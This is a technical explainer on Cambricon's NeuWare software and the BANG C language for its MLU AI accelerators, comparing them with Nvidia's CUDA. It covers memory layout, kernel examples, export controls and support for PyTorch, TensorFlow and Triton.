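# Cambricon's NeuWare software and the BANG C language as a substitute for CUDA

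## What is NeuWare, and why does Cambricon need its own software?

Cambricon (寒武纪) is a Chinese company that designs AI processors. Its main products are accelerators, which are chips on cards that slot into a server and do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks in place of the server's ordinary processor, the CPU. Cambricon calls them Machine Learning Units (MLUs). NeuWare is the software Cambricon supplies for them, from the driver to the libraries and tools. BANG C is an extension of C and C++ for programming the chips.

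Nvidia's equivalent is CUDA, the programming platform for its GPUs, which dates from 2007. Most AI software was developed on CUDA, so anyone who sells a different chip has to deal with many existing programs written for Nvidia cards.

Cambricon has worked on AI chips since 2016. ZOMI Course, a Chinese teaching series on AI systems, lists the MLU100 (2018) and MLU270 (2019) as chips for inference (running a finished model), and the MLU290 (2020), MLU370 (2021) and MLU590 (2023) as chips for training.

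### Hosts, kernels and operators

A program that uses an MLU starts on the CPU, called the host, which hands over the parts that need a lot of arithmetic. According to Cambricon's *BANG C Language Developer Guide* (2020), the host keeps control and scheduling, and the MLU does the large-scale parallel work. The MLU270, for example, has 16 cores and a peak speed of 128 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers.

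When Cambricon proposed adding MLU support to MXNet, an open-source neural network framework, it divided a job on the chip into three phases. The MLU reads its instructions and data from the host's memory, carries out the instructions, and writes the results back.

A kernel is a function that runs on the accelerator after the host launches it. An operator is one mathematical step of a neural network, carried out by one or more kernels. Cambricon's *寒武纪 BANGPy 开发者手册* (2021), the manual for a Python framework that generates BANG C code, gives two examples. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs a single built-in call. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, combines several, including an exponential and a division. A network contains many operators, and a chip maker that wants to run other people's networks has to supply kernels for every one of them or leave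 its customers to write the missing ones.

### Why a CUDA program does not run on an MLU

CUDA also has hosts and kernels, and a CUDA programmer would recognise most of the vocabulary above, but the machine code is different. Every processor has an instruction set, the fixed list of binary commands that its circuits can carry out. Nvidia's compiler turns a CUDA kernel into commands for Nvidia GPUs. An MLU has a different instruction set, which Cambricon designed for deep learning, so it can't run a compiled CUDA kernel.

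Recompiling solves only part of this problem. Somebody could in principle write a compiler that turns a kernel's CUDA C source code into MLU instructions. But a typical CUDA program does much of its computation in Nvidia's libraries, such as cuDNN for neural-network operators, and Nvidia ships those as machine code for its own chips, not as source code that could be recompiled.

The kernels are also organised differently. In CUDA, the programmer describes what one thread does to individual values and launches thousands of threads, a style called SIMT. On an MLU, one instruction handles a whole vector or tensor (SIMD), and the programmer explicitly moves the data into each core's small memories. Converting a CUDA kernel to run on an MLU means rearranging the computation, which is harder than replacing one set of commands with another.

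Moore Threads, another Chinese chip company, builds GPUs, and its MUSA kit lets developers call them much as they would with CUDA, according to *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书*, a white paper on the software of Chinese AI chips. Cambricon gave up that familiarity for a specialised design. Its *MLU100-C Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* (2018) says that an instruction set and architecture dedicated to deep learning would deliver much more performance per watt than a GPU. This is a vendor's claim about an early card, but it rests on a common engineering principle, that circuits that do fewer things can often do them with less power. Because of this design, Cambricon can't use Nvidia's software and has to write a replacement for each piece of it.

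### The stack from the bottom up

The table pairs each main part of NeuWare with the part of Nvidia's software that does roughly the same job. The paired parts match only in role. For example, a program that calls cuDNN must be changed to call CNNL, because the two libraries' functions have different names and arguments.

| Part of NeuWare | What it does | Nvidia counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| CNDRV (driver interface) | Gives software on the host control of the card | CUDA driver API |
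| CNRT (runtime) | Allocates MLU memory, copies data, launches kernels | CUDA runtime |
| CNCC and CNAS (compiler and assembler) | Turn BANG C into MLU assembly, then into machine code | nvcc and ptxas |
| CNGDB (debugger) | Helps programmers find errors in running kernels | CUDA-GDB |
| CNPerf (profiler) | Measures where a program spends its time | Nsight Systems |
| CNNL, earlier CNML (operator library) | Supplies ready-made neural-network operators | cuDNN |
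| CNCL (communication library) | Moves data between cards that share a job | NCCL |
| MagicMind (inference engine) | Optimises a trained model for running on an MLU | TensorRT |

The white paper compares the driver and runtime layer to an operating system for the chip, because it allocates memory, assigns work to the cores and lets programmers avoid dealing with registers. NeuWare offers one low-level interface across Cambricon's data-centre, edge and device chips, which should make it easier to move applications between them.

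CNRT is the part of NeuWare that a host program calls most directly. It organises work in queues, running tasks in the same queue in the order they arrive. Tasks in different queues can run at the same time. After adding a task to a queue, the host can continue with other work until it needs the result. CUDA calls these queues streams.

CNCC, CNAS and the profiler CNPerf sit beside the runtime and matter only to people who write their own kernels. According to Cambricon's *寒武纪性能剖析工具用户手册* (2021), CNPerf records how long each function takes, what called it, how much power the card draws and how busy the chip is. It can also write a timeline that opens in the Chrome browser.

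CNPerf 3.13.1, for the MLU200 series, also had limits. Switching on the hardware counters slowed the program a great deal and made the host wait for each kernel launch to finish, so a program with overlapping work behaved differently under measurement than in normal use. CNPerf recorded only the original process, not any others that the program started. This matters for training on several cards, where programmers commonly run one process per card.

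Most users never work at that level, because the operator library already has what they need. With the older library, CNML, a program creates an operator, CNML compiles it into MLU instructions at run time, and the program runs it. CNML can also fuse several operators and compile them as a unit, which makes better use of the chip. Cambricon was still updating CNML in April 2021, when it published release 7.10.2 of its *CNML Developer Guide* (2021). Cambricon's current requirements for custom operators refer to CNNL instead.

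As of February 2026, a developer using *mlu-ops*, Cambricon's public collection of BANG C operators, needs CNToolkit 4.1.0 or later, CNNL 1.28.0 or later and driver 6.0.3 or later, according to its README. CNToolkit bundles the compiler, assembler, runtime, debugger and profiler with smaller packages for jobs such as monitoring the card. In March 2021 the BANGPy manual listed CNToolkit 1.7.0 as a requirement, so the toolkit has gone through several major versions in five years. Older code and tutorials may well need changes.

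Cambricon does all this with a modest research and development staff of 887 people, four-fifths of its workforce, according to its report to investors, *2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案年度评估报告暨2026年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案* (2026). That number covers chips as well as software. The report also lists Cambricon's programming language and maths library among the company's core technologies, alongside the instruction set and processor design.

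### What a developer can get hold of

Cambricon has made some of the software around NeuWare public. Its GitHub page has 22 repositories. One of the most prominent, MLU-OPS, has 88 contributors and 853 recorded changes. Cambricon offers it as sample code for writing custom operators, so it is not a substitute for the source code of CNNL. Cambricon releases several other projects under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. These include mlu-exporter and CNStream, a framework for machine-learning pipelines. The adapter that connects PyTorch to the MLU is also public.

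The core components, CNToolkit and CNNL, however, come as ready-built packages. At the top of the MLU-OPS README, Cambricon asks anyone who wants the SDK (the development kit) or a container image (a complete software environment in one file) to contact its after-sales support team. Further down, the README gives commands for downloading the packages from Cambricon's server, but with the letter x in place of the version numbers. A student who is curious about BANG C but hasn't bought any cards may not get an answer from support.

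The copyright terms of the 2020 BANG C guide allow customers to use its information with the product but prohibit copying or distributing the guide without written permission. Its pages carry a Chinese watermark meaning "for teaching only, do not circulate", although Cambricon's own forum hosts the file. ZOMI Course describes NeuWare's price as "partly free".

Nvidia keeps most of CUDA's source code private, as Cambricon does with NeuWare. But anyone can read CUDA's manuals online, download the toolkit for free, and try it on a gaming card at home.

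### The Entity List

US export controls also constrain Cambricon. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of organisations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) added ten companies with Cambricon in their names, effective 16 December 2022. They belonged to a group of 21 Chinese organisations, which also included the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The department said it listed the group for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization". It described the members as major AI chip businesses that either are government organisations supporting the Chinese military or have close ties to such organisations.

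The terms are about as strict as the list allows. The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The entries also carry a "footnote 4" designation, which applies the foreign direct product rule. For companies under footnote 4, this rule extends the regulations to normally exempt products, those made outside the United States with little or no American content, if the maker relied on certain American semiconductor technology or software. Lincoln Daily News' *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* described the effect as blocking the companies' access to technology made anywhere in the world with US equipment.

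This is serious for Cambricon, which designs chips and pays others to make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made the MLU220 and MLU270 on its 16-nanometre process. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so it now needs a US licence to make chips for Cambricon. Synopsys and Cadence, the American companies that dominate chip-design software, also need one to supply Cambricon with their tools. Even selling Cambricon an ordinary Intel processor for a test machine requires a licence. MLU-OPS supports only hosts with x86-64 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, but Cambricon's customers can buy those under the normal rules if they are not on the list themselves.

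The restriction mostly does not cover open-source software. The 2022 rule does not mention it, but the EAR generally exclude software published for anyone to obtain and redistribute, except for some encryption code. This exclusion applies to PyTorch, as well as to LLVM and Protocol Buffers, two projects of American origin that a developer has to install before building MLU-OPS. Cambricon can keep downloading all three and adapting them to its chips. The exclusion does not apply to unpublished code or technical advice from an American company.

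So the listing leaves NeuWare legal to write and use, but puts indirect pressure on it. CNCC produces machine code only for MLUs, so people without access to a card can read the MLU-OPS source but cannot run a kernel or measure its speed. Cambricon sells its data-centre products as cards and complete machines, so most people with access work for an organisation that has bought some, or rent time from one.

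The number of cards depends on how many chips factories can make for Cambricon without an American licence. Those factories have evidently delivered some chips, since revenue rose 453% in 2025 to about 6.5 billion yuan, according to Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026). But the pool of people who can learn BANG C, report bugs and port programs can grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware, whereas CUDA built its following on graphics cards that people already owned.

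## How does a programmer write a kernel in BANG C?

A BANG C kernel looks much like an ordinary C function, except that it explicitly copies data between memories and calls built-in functions that work on whole arrays.

Cambricon's 2020 guide, release 2.4.1, teaches the language mostly on the MLU270. It predates the MLU370 and MLU590, so its memory sizes don't apply to them, and some of its syntax is out of date. The guide marks a kernel with the keyword `__mlu_entry__` and launches it with the runtime function `cnrtInvokeKernel_V2`. Newer code, including the kernels in MLU-OPS, uses `__mlu_global__` and a launch with triple angle brackets, as in CUDA. Early signs of both appear in the 2020 guide, where one rule mentions `mlu_global` beside `mlu_entry` and a diagram labels a kernel `<<<UNION2>>>`.

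### Cores and memories

The MLU270's 16 cores form four clusters of four. Each core has two small memories of its own, each cluster has a memory that its cores share, and the card has 16 or 32 GB of ordinary DRAM outside the chip.

| Memory | Size on the MLU270 | Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAM | 512 KB per core | One core | Inputs and results of vector calculations |
| WRAM | 1 MB per core | One core | Weights for convolutions and fully connected layers |
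| SRAM | 2 MB per cluster | Four cores | Passing and sharing data within a cluster |
| LDRAM | Configurable part of the DRAM | One core | Temporary data that doesn't fit in NRAM |
| GDRAM | Configurable part of the DRAM | All cores | Inputs and outputs of kernels |

Vector instructions work only on data in NRAM. To add two arrays in GDRAM, a kernel must first copy them to NRAM with `__memcpy`, whose last argument gives the direction, for example `GDRAM2NRAM`. The compiler moves single numbers between memory and registers automatically, so a beginner can write a plain C loop over an array in GDRAM and get the right answer, but the loop will run slowly.

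NRAM space is limited. The assembler reserves some of it, and local variables go there too by default. If a kernel's arrays need more space than the core has, the assembler stops with an error.

A CUDA programmer can also manage a small on-chip memory by hand, and often does so for speed, but doesn't have to, because a GPU fetches data from its DRAM through caches automatically. The MLU270 has a cache for read-only data that several cores use, but vector instructions still need their data in NRAM.

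### Tasks and queues

A kernel launch divides the work into tasks, and each task runs on one core. The programmer chooses how many cores the kernel occupies. A Block task takes one core, Union1 takes a cluster of four, Union2 takes eight and Union4 takes all 16.

The programmer also sets the number of tasks, in up to three dimensions. For a Union launch, the first dimension must be a multiple of the number of cores, or the runtime reports an error. There can be more tasks than cores. In one of Cambricon's examples, a Union2 launch has 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 tasks, which eight cores complete in four rounds. Every core runs the same code and reads a built-in variable, `taskId`, to find its share of the data.

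Cores sometimes have to wait for each other, for example before one of them adds up the others' results. `__sync_cluster` makes the cores of a cluster wait until all four have reached the same point, and `__sync_all` does this for every core in the launch. The programmer must also prevent two cores from writing to the same place at once. In DRAM, two cores must not change the same 32-byte row at the same time, even if they are changing different values in it.

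Kernels in different queues can run on the chip at the same time if enough clusters are free. When a Union2 kernel and a Union1 kernel are running, they occupy three clusters, so a Union4 kernel has to wait for both to finish, and the fourth cluster may stand idle. According to the guide, the launch function was still synchronous in 2020, so the host waited for each kernel to finish, and a single-threaded host program couldn't yet run kernels concurrently.

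### From source file to program

The kernel goes in a file ending in `.mlu` and the host program in an ordinary C++ file. CNCC compiles the kernel to MLISA, the MLU's assembly language, and calls CNAS itself to finish the job. A standard compiler such as g++ handles the host program, and the host's linker then joins the two results with the CNRT library. A small build takes three commands:

```
cncc -c --bang-mlu-arch=MLU270 add.mlu -o add.o
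g++ -c main.cpp -I/usr/local/neuware/include
g++ add.o main.o -o add -L/usr/local/neuware/lib64 -lcnrt
```

CNCC does not optimise code by default, so anyone who wants to measure speed should set a higher optimisation level. Giving `MLU200` as the architecture produces one file with code for both the MLU220 and the MLU270.

The host program in the 2020 guide is verbose by CUDA standards. It allocates memory on the card, copies the inputs over, packs the kernel's arguments into a buffer one at a time, creates a queue, sets the number and type of tasks, launches the kernel and copies the result back. If the kernel uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, the host must also convert its data, because C++ had no standard type for them.

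The CNGDB debugger can pause a kernel at a chosen line and switch between cores. The kernel must be compiled with debugging information and without optimisation, according to a lab manual from the Institute of Computing Technology that Cambricon hosts on its forum. Programmers can also print values with `__bang_printf`. Each call can add more than 30 machine instructions, which take up almost 2 KB of instruction cache, so Cambricon advises removing the calls from finished programs.

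### Adding two arrays

The guide's simplest parallel example adds two arrays of 16,384 numbers. It uses a Union4 launch with 16 tasks, so each core handles 1,024 numbers. The printed listing doesn't compile: it leaves out the return type `void`, runs the keyword and the function's name together, and writes `taskID` for `taskId`. A corrected version, with clearer variable names, looks like this:

```c
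#include "mlu.h"
#define N 1024

__mlu_entry__ void add(float *x, float *y, float *z) {
  __nram__ float x_part[N];
  __nram__ float y_part[N];
  int start = taskId * N;

  __memcpy(x_part, x + start, N * sizeof(float), GDRAM2NRAM);
  __memcpy(y_part, y + start, N * sizeof(float), GDRAM2NRAM);
  __bang_add(x_part, x_part, y_part, N);
  __memcpy(z + start, x_part, N * sizeof(float), NRAM2GDRAM);
}
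```

The core with `taskId` 3, for example, starts at position 3,072. It copies 1,024 numbers from each input into its NRAM and adds them with one call to `__bang_add`. The sums overwrite `x_part`, so the kernel doesn't need a third array. The core then copies the sums to the same positions in the output. The two arrays take up 8 KB of the core's 512 KB, so each core could handle far more numbers at a time.

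The same addition in CUDA needs only two lines. As NVIDIA's programming guide explains, each thread has its own number, which the kernel uses here to pick one pair:

```c
__global__ void add(float *x, float *y, float *z, int n) {
  int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
  if (i < n) z[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}
```

A CUDA launch with 64 blocks of 256 threads uses the SIMT model, in which each of the 16,384 threads adds one pair. The code contains no arrays for on-chip memory and no copying, and the programmer doesn't have to decide how many numbers to process at a time. The BANG C version uses SIMD, with 16 tasks that each pass 1,024 pairs to one vector operation.

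The difference grows when the data doesn't divide evenly. In CUDA, the test `i < n` switches off the surplus threads, whereas a BANG C programmer has to handle the leftover numbers separately. The lab manual that Cambricon hosts has students write an operator that subtracts one array from another and raises the result to a power. Vector operations there need lengths that are multiples of 64, and the exercise works in chunks of 256. If the array length isn't a multiple of 256, the kernel runs the loop once more for the remainder. A full-sized copy in that last round would run past the end of the arrays, so the programmer has to either allocate spare space or shorten the copy.

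### Making a Fourier transform faster

A working kernel still needs optimizing, because a naive one uses very little of an MLU. Cambricon gives rough speedups for individual optimizations on the MLU270. Multiplying two arrays in a loop is about 10 times faster if they are in NRAM instead of GDRAM. Using a built-in array function instead of a loop to pick the larger of two numbers is about 40 times faster for 8,192 numbers and about 150 times faster for 65,535.

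The guide's longest example combines several such changes in a discrete Fourier transform, which finds how strongly each frequency is present in a signal. For a signal x of N numbers, the kernel calculates two sums for every frequency k:

real(k) = Σ x(n) · cos(2πkn/N)

imag(k) = −Σ x(n) · sin(2πkn/N)

The strength of frequency k is √(real(k)² + imag(k)²). With N = 128, there are 128 frequencies and 128 terms in each sum, so the simplest program runs its inner loop 16,384 times and calculates a sine and a cosine each time. All five versions run on one core.

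| Version | Speed relative to the first | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loops, data in GDRAM | 1 | – |
| Data in NRAM | 1.49 | 1.5 times |
| Vector functions for the last step | 10.65 | 7.1 times |
| Convolutions instead of loops | 29.27 | 2.7 times |
| Sine and cosine tables from the host | 1,794 | 61 times |

**Data in NRAM.** The kernel copies the signal to NRAM at the start and the result back to GDRAM at the end. The loops stay the same, and the core still computes each sine and cosine individually, so the gain is modest.

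**Vector functions for the last step.** The kernel now stores all 128 real and imaginary sums in arrays. Four built-in calls then square both arrays, add them and take the square roots. The reported gain is suspiciously large for this change. If the change alone produced it, the 128 final steps would have taken 86% of the running time, with each taking nearly 800 times as long as one pass through the inner loop, including its sine and cosine calculations. Cambricon gives no running times that would explain this, and the measured program may well have differed from the printed one in other ways.

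Cambricon first removes some repeated arithmetic, for example by calculating 2π/N only once. In a larger change, it replaces the loops that compute the sums with multiplication of the signal by two 128 × 128 tables, one of cosines and one of sines. The MLU has fast hardware for convolution, and a convolution with a 1 × 1 window is exactly this kind of multiplication. The kernel therefore fills a table with the products k·n, multiplies it by 2π/N, and applies the built-in sine and cosine functions to the whole table. It converts the results to 16-bit integers, rearranges them into the order the convolution hardware requires, copies them to WRAM and calls `__bang_conv` twice.

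**Tables from the host.** The sines and cosines don't depend on the signal, so the host can calculate them once and pass them to the kernel. The 61-fold gain implies that building the tables had taken about 98% of the previous version's time. The kernel's timing presumably no longer includes that work. Leaving it out is reasonable for a program that transforms thousands of signals with the same tables, but it makes the figure of 1,794 misleading for a single signal.

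The result also looks better because it is measured against a plain loop on one core, which is about the slowest way to use an MLU. The guide includes no comparison with a GPU or even a CPU. All five versions use the direct method, whose work grows with N², while standard libraries use the fast Fourier transform, which needs far fewer operations. So the example is good evidence of how much speed a BANG C programmer can lose by writing ordinary C, but it doesn't show how the MLU270 compares with Nvidia's cards.

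The last two listings need repair before use. The convolution version copies the floating-point signal as if it were 16-bit integers. It also converts the sines and cosines with a scale setting that, by the guide's formula, keeps only whole numbers, leaving little besides −1, 0 and 1. The final version's parameter list breaks off midway, and the code puts the tables in NRAM although convolution weights must be in WRAM. Cambricon reports no accuracy for any version.

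### Running out of NRAM

The convolution version's arrays must also fit in NRAM. It declares four 128 × 128 arrays of 4-byte numbers, which take 64 KB each, and two arrays of 16-bit integers, which take another 64 KB together. The total is 320 KB, which fits in an NRAM of 512 KB.

If N doubles to 256, every table becomes four times as large. The four floating-point arrays need 1 MB and the integer arrays 256 KB, and the assembler rejects the program. One of the arrays is never used, but deleting it still leaves a total of 1 MB. The programmer has to build the tables in pieces, for example 64 rows at a time, which takes four rounds and uses as much memory as the original program. A CUDA programmer who kept such tables in the GPU's main memory could double N without restructuring the kernel.

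### Moving a kernel to another chip

A kernel that works on one MLU may need changes to work on the next. Cambricon lists the differences between the MLU100 and the MLU270, and many concern the sizes that built-in functions accept.

| Operation | MLU100 | MLU270 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy between DRAM and NRAM | Multiples of 32 bytes | Any number of bytes |
| Copy within NRAM | Multiples of 32 bytes | Multiples of 128 bytes |
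| Copy to or from WRAM | Multiples of 512 bytes | Multiples of 512 bytes |
| Copy to or from SRAM | Not available | Available |
| Transpose a table | Sides in multiples of 16 numbers | Sides in multiples of 128 bytes |

Some rules are looser on the MLU270 than on the MLU100, and others are stricter. A 16 × 16 table of 16-bit numbers meets the MLU100's rule for transposing, but the MLU270 requires each side to be a multiple of 64. The programmer must therefore pad the table to 64 × 64, which is 16 times as many numbers.

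Differences in what a function returns are more dangerous because the program may run without an error message. `__bang_select` selects numbers from an array and writes their count in front of them. The count takes 32 bytes on the MLU100 and 128 bytes on the MLU270, so code that skips only 32 bytes to reach the first selected number reads the wrong data on the newer chip. `__bang_max`, which finds the largest number in an array and its position, may also return the position differently on the two chips.

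The number of cores also changes between chips. The MLU100 has 32 cores in eight clusters, so a Union8 launch can occupy all of them, but the MLU270 has only four clusters. A kernel can adapt to the difference if it divides its data by the built-in variable `taskDim`, the total number of tasks. The array addition above assumes 16 tasks of 1,024 numbers, so it can't adapt.

Cambricon renamed about 50 built-in functions in BANG C 1.3.0. For example, `__sv_add` became `__bang_add`. Cambricon promised to keep the old names working for two more versions. Some examples in the 2020 guide still use an old name, `__max`.

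A company with many kernels of its own therefore has to recompile, test and sometimes rewrite them for each new generation of Cambricon chips. CUDA kernels also need retuning to run as fast as possible on a new GPU. But old ones usually still run, because Nvidia's compiler can store a program in an intermediate form called PTX, which the driver translates for later GPUs.

### Writing kernels in Python

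BANGPy lets programmers avoid some of this detail. It can produce BANG C source code, a library for the host, or a module that programmers can run immediately to check the results. Version 1.1.0 supports the MLU270, MLU290 and MLU370.

Cambricon offers two levels of control. With the higher-level interface, TensorOp, the programmer writes a formula and BANGPy takes care of the on-chip memory. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, for instance, is a single line: `0.5 * tsop.log((1 + x) / (1 - x))`. The lower-level interface, TCP, stays closer to BANG C. The core of an array addition looks like this:

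```python
bp.memcpy(x_nram, x[start:stop])
bp.memcpy(y_nram, y[start:stop])
bp.add(z_nram, x_nram, y_nram)
bp.memcpy(z[start:stop], z_nram)
```

The programmer no longer writes byte counts or copy directions, but still has to divide the data among the cores and choose pieces that fit in NRAM. BANGPy can reuse memory automatically and arrange the work as a pipeline. The programmer can also combine the two interfaces, using TCP only for the operators where speed matters most.

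It's unclear whether Cambricon still maintains BANGPy. It published four versions between November 2020 and March 2021, and the last requires Python 3.5 and Ubuntu 16.04. Python's developers had stopped supporting 3.5 by then, and standard support for Ubuntu 16.04 ended a month later. It makes sense to ask Cambricon about BANGPy's status before starting a project, or to look at Triton and TileLang, two newer ways to write kernels in Python.

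## How do PyTorch and TensorFlow programs run on Cambricon chips?

Most MLU users write Python for a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and never write BANG C. The framework breaks a neural network into operators and sends each one to a backend, the code that connects the framework to a particular kind of chip. Cambricon's backend then calls the matching function in CNNL, the operator library, or a custom kernel if the library doesn't have one.

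### Following one matrix multiplication

This PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an MLU:

```python
import torch
import torch_mlu

a = torch.randn(1024, 1024, device="mlu")
b = torch.randn(1024, 1024, device="mlu")
c = a @ b
```

The second line loads torch_mlu, Cambricon's adapter. PyTorch keeps a table of which function to call for each operator on each kind of device, with a spare entry, PrivateUse1, for chips that PyTorch's own code doesn't cover. An adapter fills in that entry when it loads. Apple's engineers used PrivateUse1 to connect PyTorch to ML Compute, a framework for Macs.

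The last line then goes through these steps:

1. Python turns `a @ b` into a call to PyTorch's matrix multiplication operator, `mm`.
2. PyTorch sees that both matrices are on an MLU and looks up the function for that device. During training, it also records the operation so that it can calculate gradients later.
3. The adapter's function allocates memory for the result, describes the three matrices to CNNL and calls CNNL's matrix multiplication.
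4. CNNL chooses a kernel and adds it to a CNRT queue. The chip's cores copy pieces of the matrices into their own memories, multiply them and write the result to the card's main memory.
5. Python carries on without waiting, until the program needs the actual numbers, for example to print `c`.

Because of the last step, a script that times the multiplication with Python's clock measures little more than the launch, unless it waits for the chip to finish before reading the end time. The same is true on Nvidia's cards.

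### From patches to a plug-in

Cambricon's earlier adapter, *CATCH*, was more awkward to install. It came with patches to PyTorch's source code, so users had to either apply them and rebuild PyTorch or use a ready-made container image. CATCH supports the MLU370 and can train on one card or several. For inference, it can run a network layer by layer (eager mode) or combine operators (fusion mode), using TorchScript, PyTorch's older way of saving a model as a fixed graph.

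Patches tie an adapter to one version of PyTorch, and Cambricon has to redo them for the next one. Cambricon's *Yolov5 pytorch mlu移植教程* (2023), a tutorial on running an object-detection model on the MLU270, uses PyTorch 1.3.0, released in 2019. The model's developers had used 1.8, which saves models in a compressed format that 1.3.0 can't open. The reader therefore has to install PyTorch 1.8 on a CPU and convert the model file to the old format before starting the port.

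The newer adapter, torch_mlu, is a plug-in with its own version number, and it stays much closer to PyTorch's latest release. Cambricon's *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型* (2025), a guide to running a DeepSeek language model, uses torch_mlu 1.28.0 with PyTorch 2.7.1, which was then less than four months old and one major release behind the newest.

The number of operators the adapter covers is harder to determine. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, counting variants, but it builds many of them from simpler ones, so Cambricon doesn't have to write a function for each. Cambricon lists the operators CATCH supports, and their restrictions, in separate documentation, and the project's front page gives no total. A percentage wouldn't help much, since a single missing operator can stop a network from running. An adapter can avoid the error by running that operator on the CPU, but then the data has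 to be copied to the host and back, which may be very slow if it happens in every layer.

### Converting a CUDA script

Many PyTorch scripts mention CUDA by name, even if their authors never wrote a CUDA kernel. To run on an MLU, they need changes like these:

| In a script for Nvidia cards | In a script for MLUs |
|---|---|
| `device="cuda"` | `device="mlu"` |
| `torch.cuda.current_device()` | `torch.mlu.current_device()` |
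| `"nccl"` for communication between cards | `"cncl"` |
| `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` to select cards | `MLU_VISIBLE_DEVICES` |

Cambricon has a conversion script, `torch_gpu2mlu.py`, that makes replacements of this kind. They are enough for a program that uses only standard PyTorch operators. But if a program includes its own CUDA C kernels, or installs a package that contains some (fast implementations of attention often do), somebody has to rewrite those kernels or find an MLU version.

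Libraries built on PyTorch may also need their own code for the MLU. DeepSpeed, which splits the training of large models across many cards, has one 300-line file for each type of chip. The MLU file, *mlu_accelerator.py*, names the device `mlu` and its communication library `cncl`. A script that gets the current device from DeepSpeed, instead of hard-coding "cuda", needs no conversion there.

### When an operator is missing

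In the lab manual that Cambricon hosts, students also add their subtract-and-power operator, PowerDifference, to TensorFlow. They need it for a style-transfer network, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The manual uses the textbook's names, BCL for the language and DLP for the chip, but the compiler commands are for Cambricon's MLU200 series. The manual estimates the work at about 150 lines of code and 10 hours.

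The kernel has fewer than 40 lines. It calculates the power by repeated multiplication, so it works only for whole powers of 1 or more. For a power of 0, it returns the difference instead of 1. The students test it with a small host program that runs it on 32,768 pairs of numbers and compares the results with the CPU's.

Next, they wrap the kernel so that CNML, the older operator library, can treat it like one of its own operators. This takes one function to create the operator and another to run it. They then connect it to TensorFlow through five layers:

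| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| MLULib | Calls the two wrapper functions |
| MLUOp | Builds the TensorFlow operator from one or more library operators |
| MLUStream | Creates the operator and connects it to a runtime queue |
| MLUOpKernel | Defines the class that TensorFlow calls |
| Registration | Makes the operator available to TensorFlow programs |

Most of this work is connecting the operator to TensorFlow. The code for that goes into TensorFlow's own source folders, so the students then have to rebuild TensorFlow. The 10-hour estimate is for beginners, but it assumes they only fill in the blanks in the manual's half-finished code. An engineer with a more complicated operator and no template could easily need longer.

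Programmers can often avoid writing a kernel. In PyTorch, for example, `(x - y) ** z` computes the same result as PowerDifference using two standard operators. The drawback is that the chip writes the difference to its main memory after the first operator and reads it back for the second, whereas a single kernel can keep it in NRAM.

### What happened to TensorFlow support?

The lab's method is old. It relies on CNML, and since version 2.5 in 2021, TensorFlow has had a plug-in system that lets developers add new chips without editing its source code. Cambricon's recent publicity is about other software. Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders* names PyTorch, vLLM and Diffusers (a library for image generators) as examples of frameworks with native support, but not TensorFlow.

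TensorFlow programs may still run on MLUs, but anyone with a lot of TensorFlow code should ask Cambricon which version it supports before buying cards. Cambricon also proposed an `mlu` device type for MXNet, which the Apache Software Foundation retired in 2023.

### Triton, torch.compile and TileLang

Triton is a Python-based language for writing kernels, which OpenAI developed for GPUs. The array addition from the previous section looks like this in Triton:

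```python
@triton.jit
def add(x, y, z, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    ok = i < n
    total = tl.load(x + i, mask=ok) + tl.load(y + i, mask=ok)
    tl.store(z + i, total, mask=ok)
```

Each instance of the kernel adds one block of numbers, and the condition `i < n` keeps the last block from running past the end of the arrays. The programmer doesn't declare arrays in NRAM or choose the direction of a memory copy. Triton also suits an MLU better than CUDA C does, because a Triton kernel works on blocks of data, as the MLU's vector instructions do.

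Cambricon has published part of its Triton compiler, *triton-linalg*, which translates Triton kernels into Linalg, a standard compiler format for operations on whole arrays. Triton's `tt.dot`, for instance, becomes a matrix multiplication in Linalg. Another compiler then has to turn the Linalg code into MLU instructions.

Memory access is the hard part, because a Triton kernel only lists the addresses it reads. According to the blogger tfruan2000, triton-linalg analyses these addresses and uses a plain copy if they are adjacent, or a "gather", which appears slower, if they are scattered. A kernel that runs well on a GPU could therefore run badly on an MLU if the compiler fails to recognise a simple pattern.

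中财网's *寒武纪Triton-MLU突破 国模国芯协同加速落地* (2026), a brief for investors, reports that Cambricon's Triton-MLU compiler made Softmax 18.4 times faster, but gives no baseline. It does give one for matrix multiplication, where Triton kernels ran at 1.03 times the speed of PyTorch on average and 4.5 times at best. With a best case so far above the average, Triton was probably slower than PyTorch in some other cases. Roughly matching the standard library would still be a good result for kernels that are much easier to write. Cambricon also offers Triton MLU Skill, a tool that automatically optimises kernels written for GPUs.

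Versions are also a problem with Triton, because at least one public Cambricon backend uses 3.2 while the main project has reached 3.7. A new kernel may therefore use features that the MLU compiler doesn't have. Developers also have to build triton-linalg together with Triton. With Triton 3.7, PyTorch introduced extensions that Triton loads at runtime, which may eventually make this easier.

Triton matters even to people who never write a kernel, because of `torch.compile`. This PyTorch function merges operators into fewer kernels, which reduces trips to main memory. On GPUs its usual compiler, Inductor, generates Triton code, so a good Triton compiler for the MLU would provide much of what `torch.compile` needs there. DeepSpeed already specifies Inductor as the compiler for MLUs. But the DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp guide turns on eager mode, which skips compilation, so it isn't evidence that `torch.compile`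 works well on a large language model.

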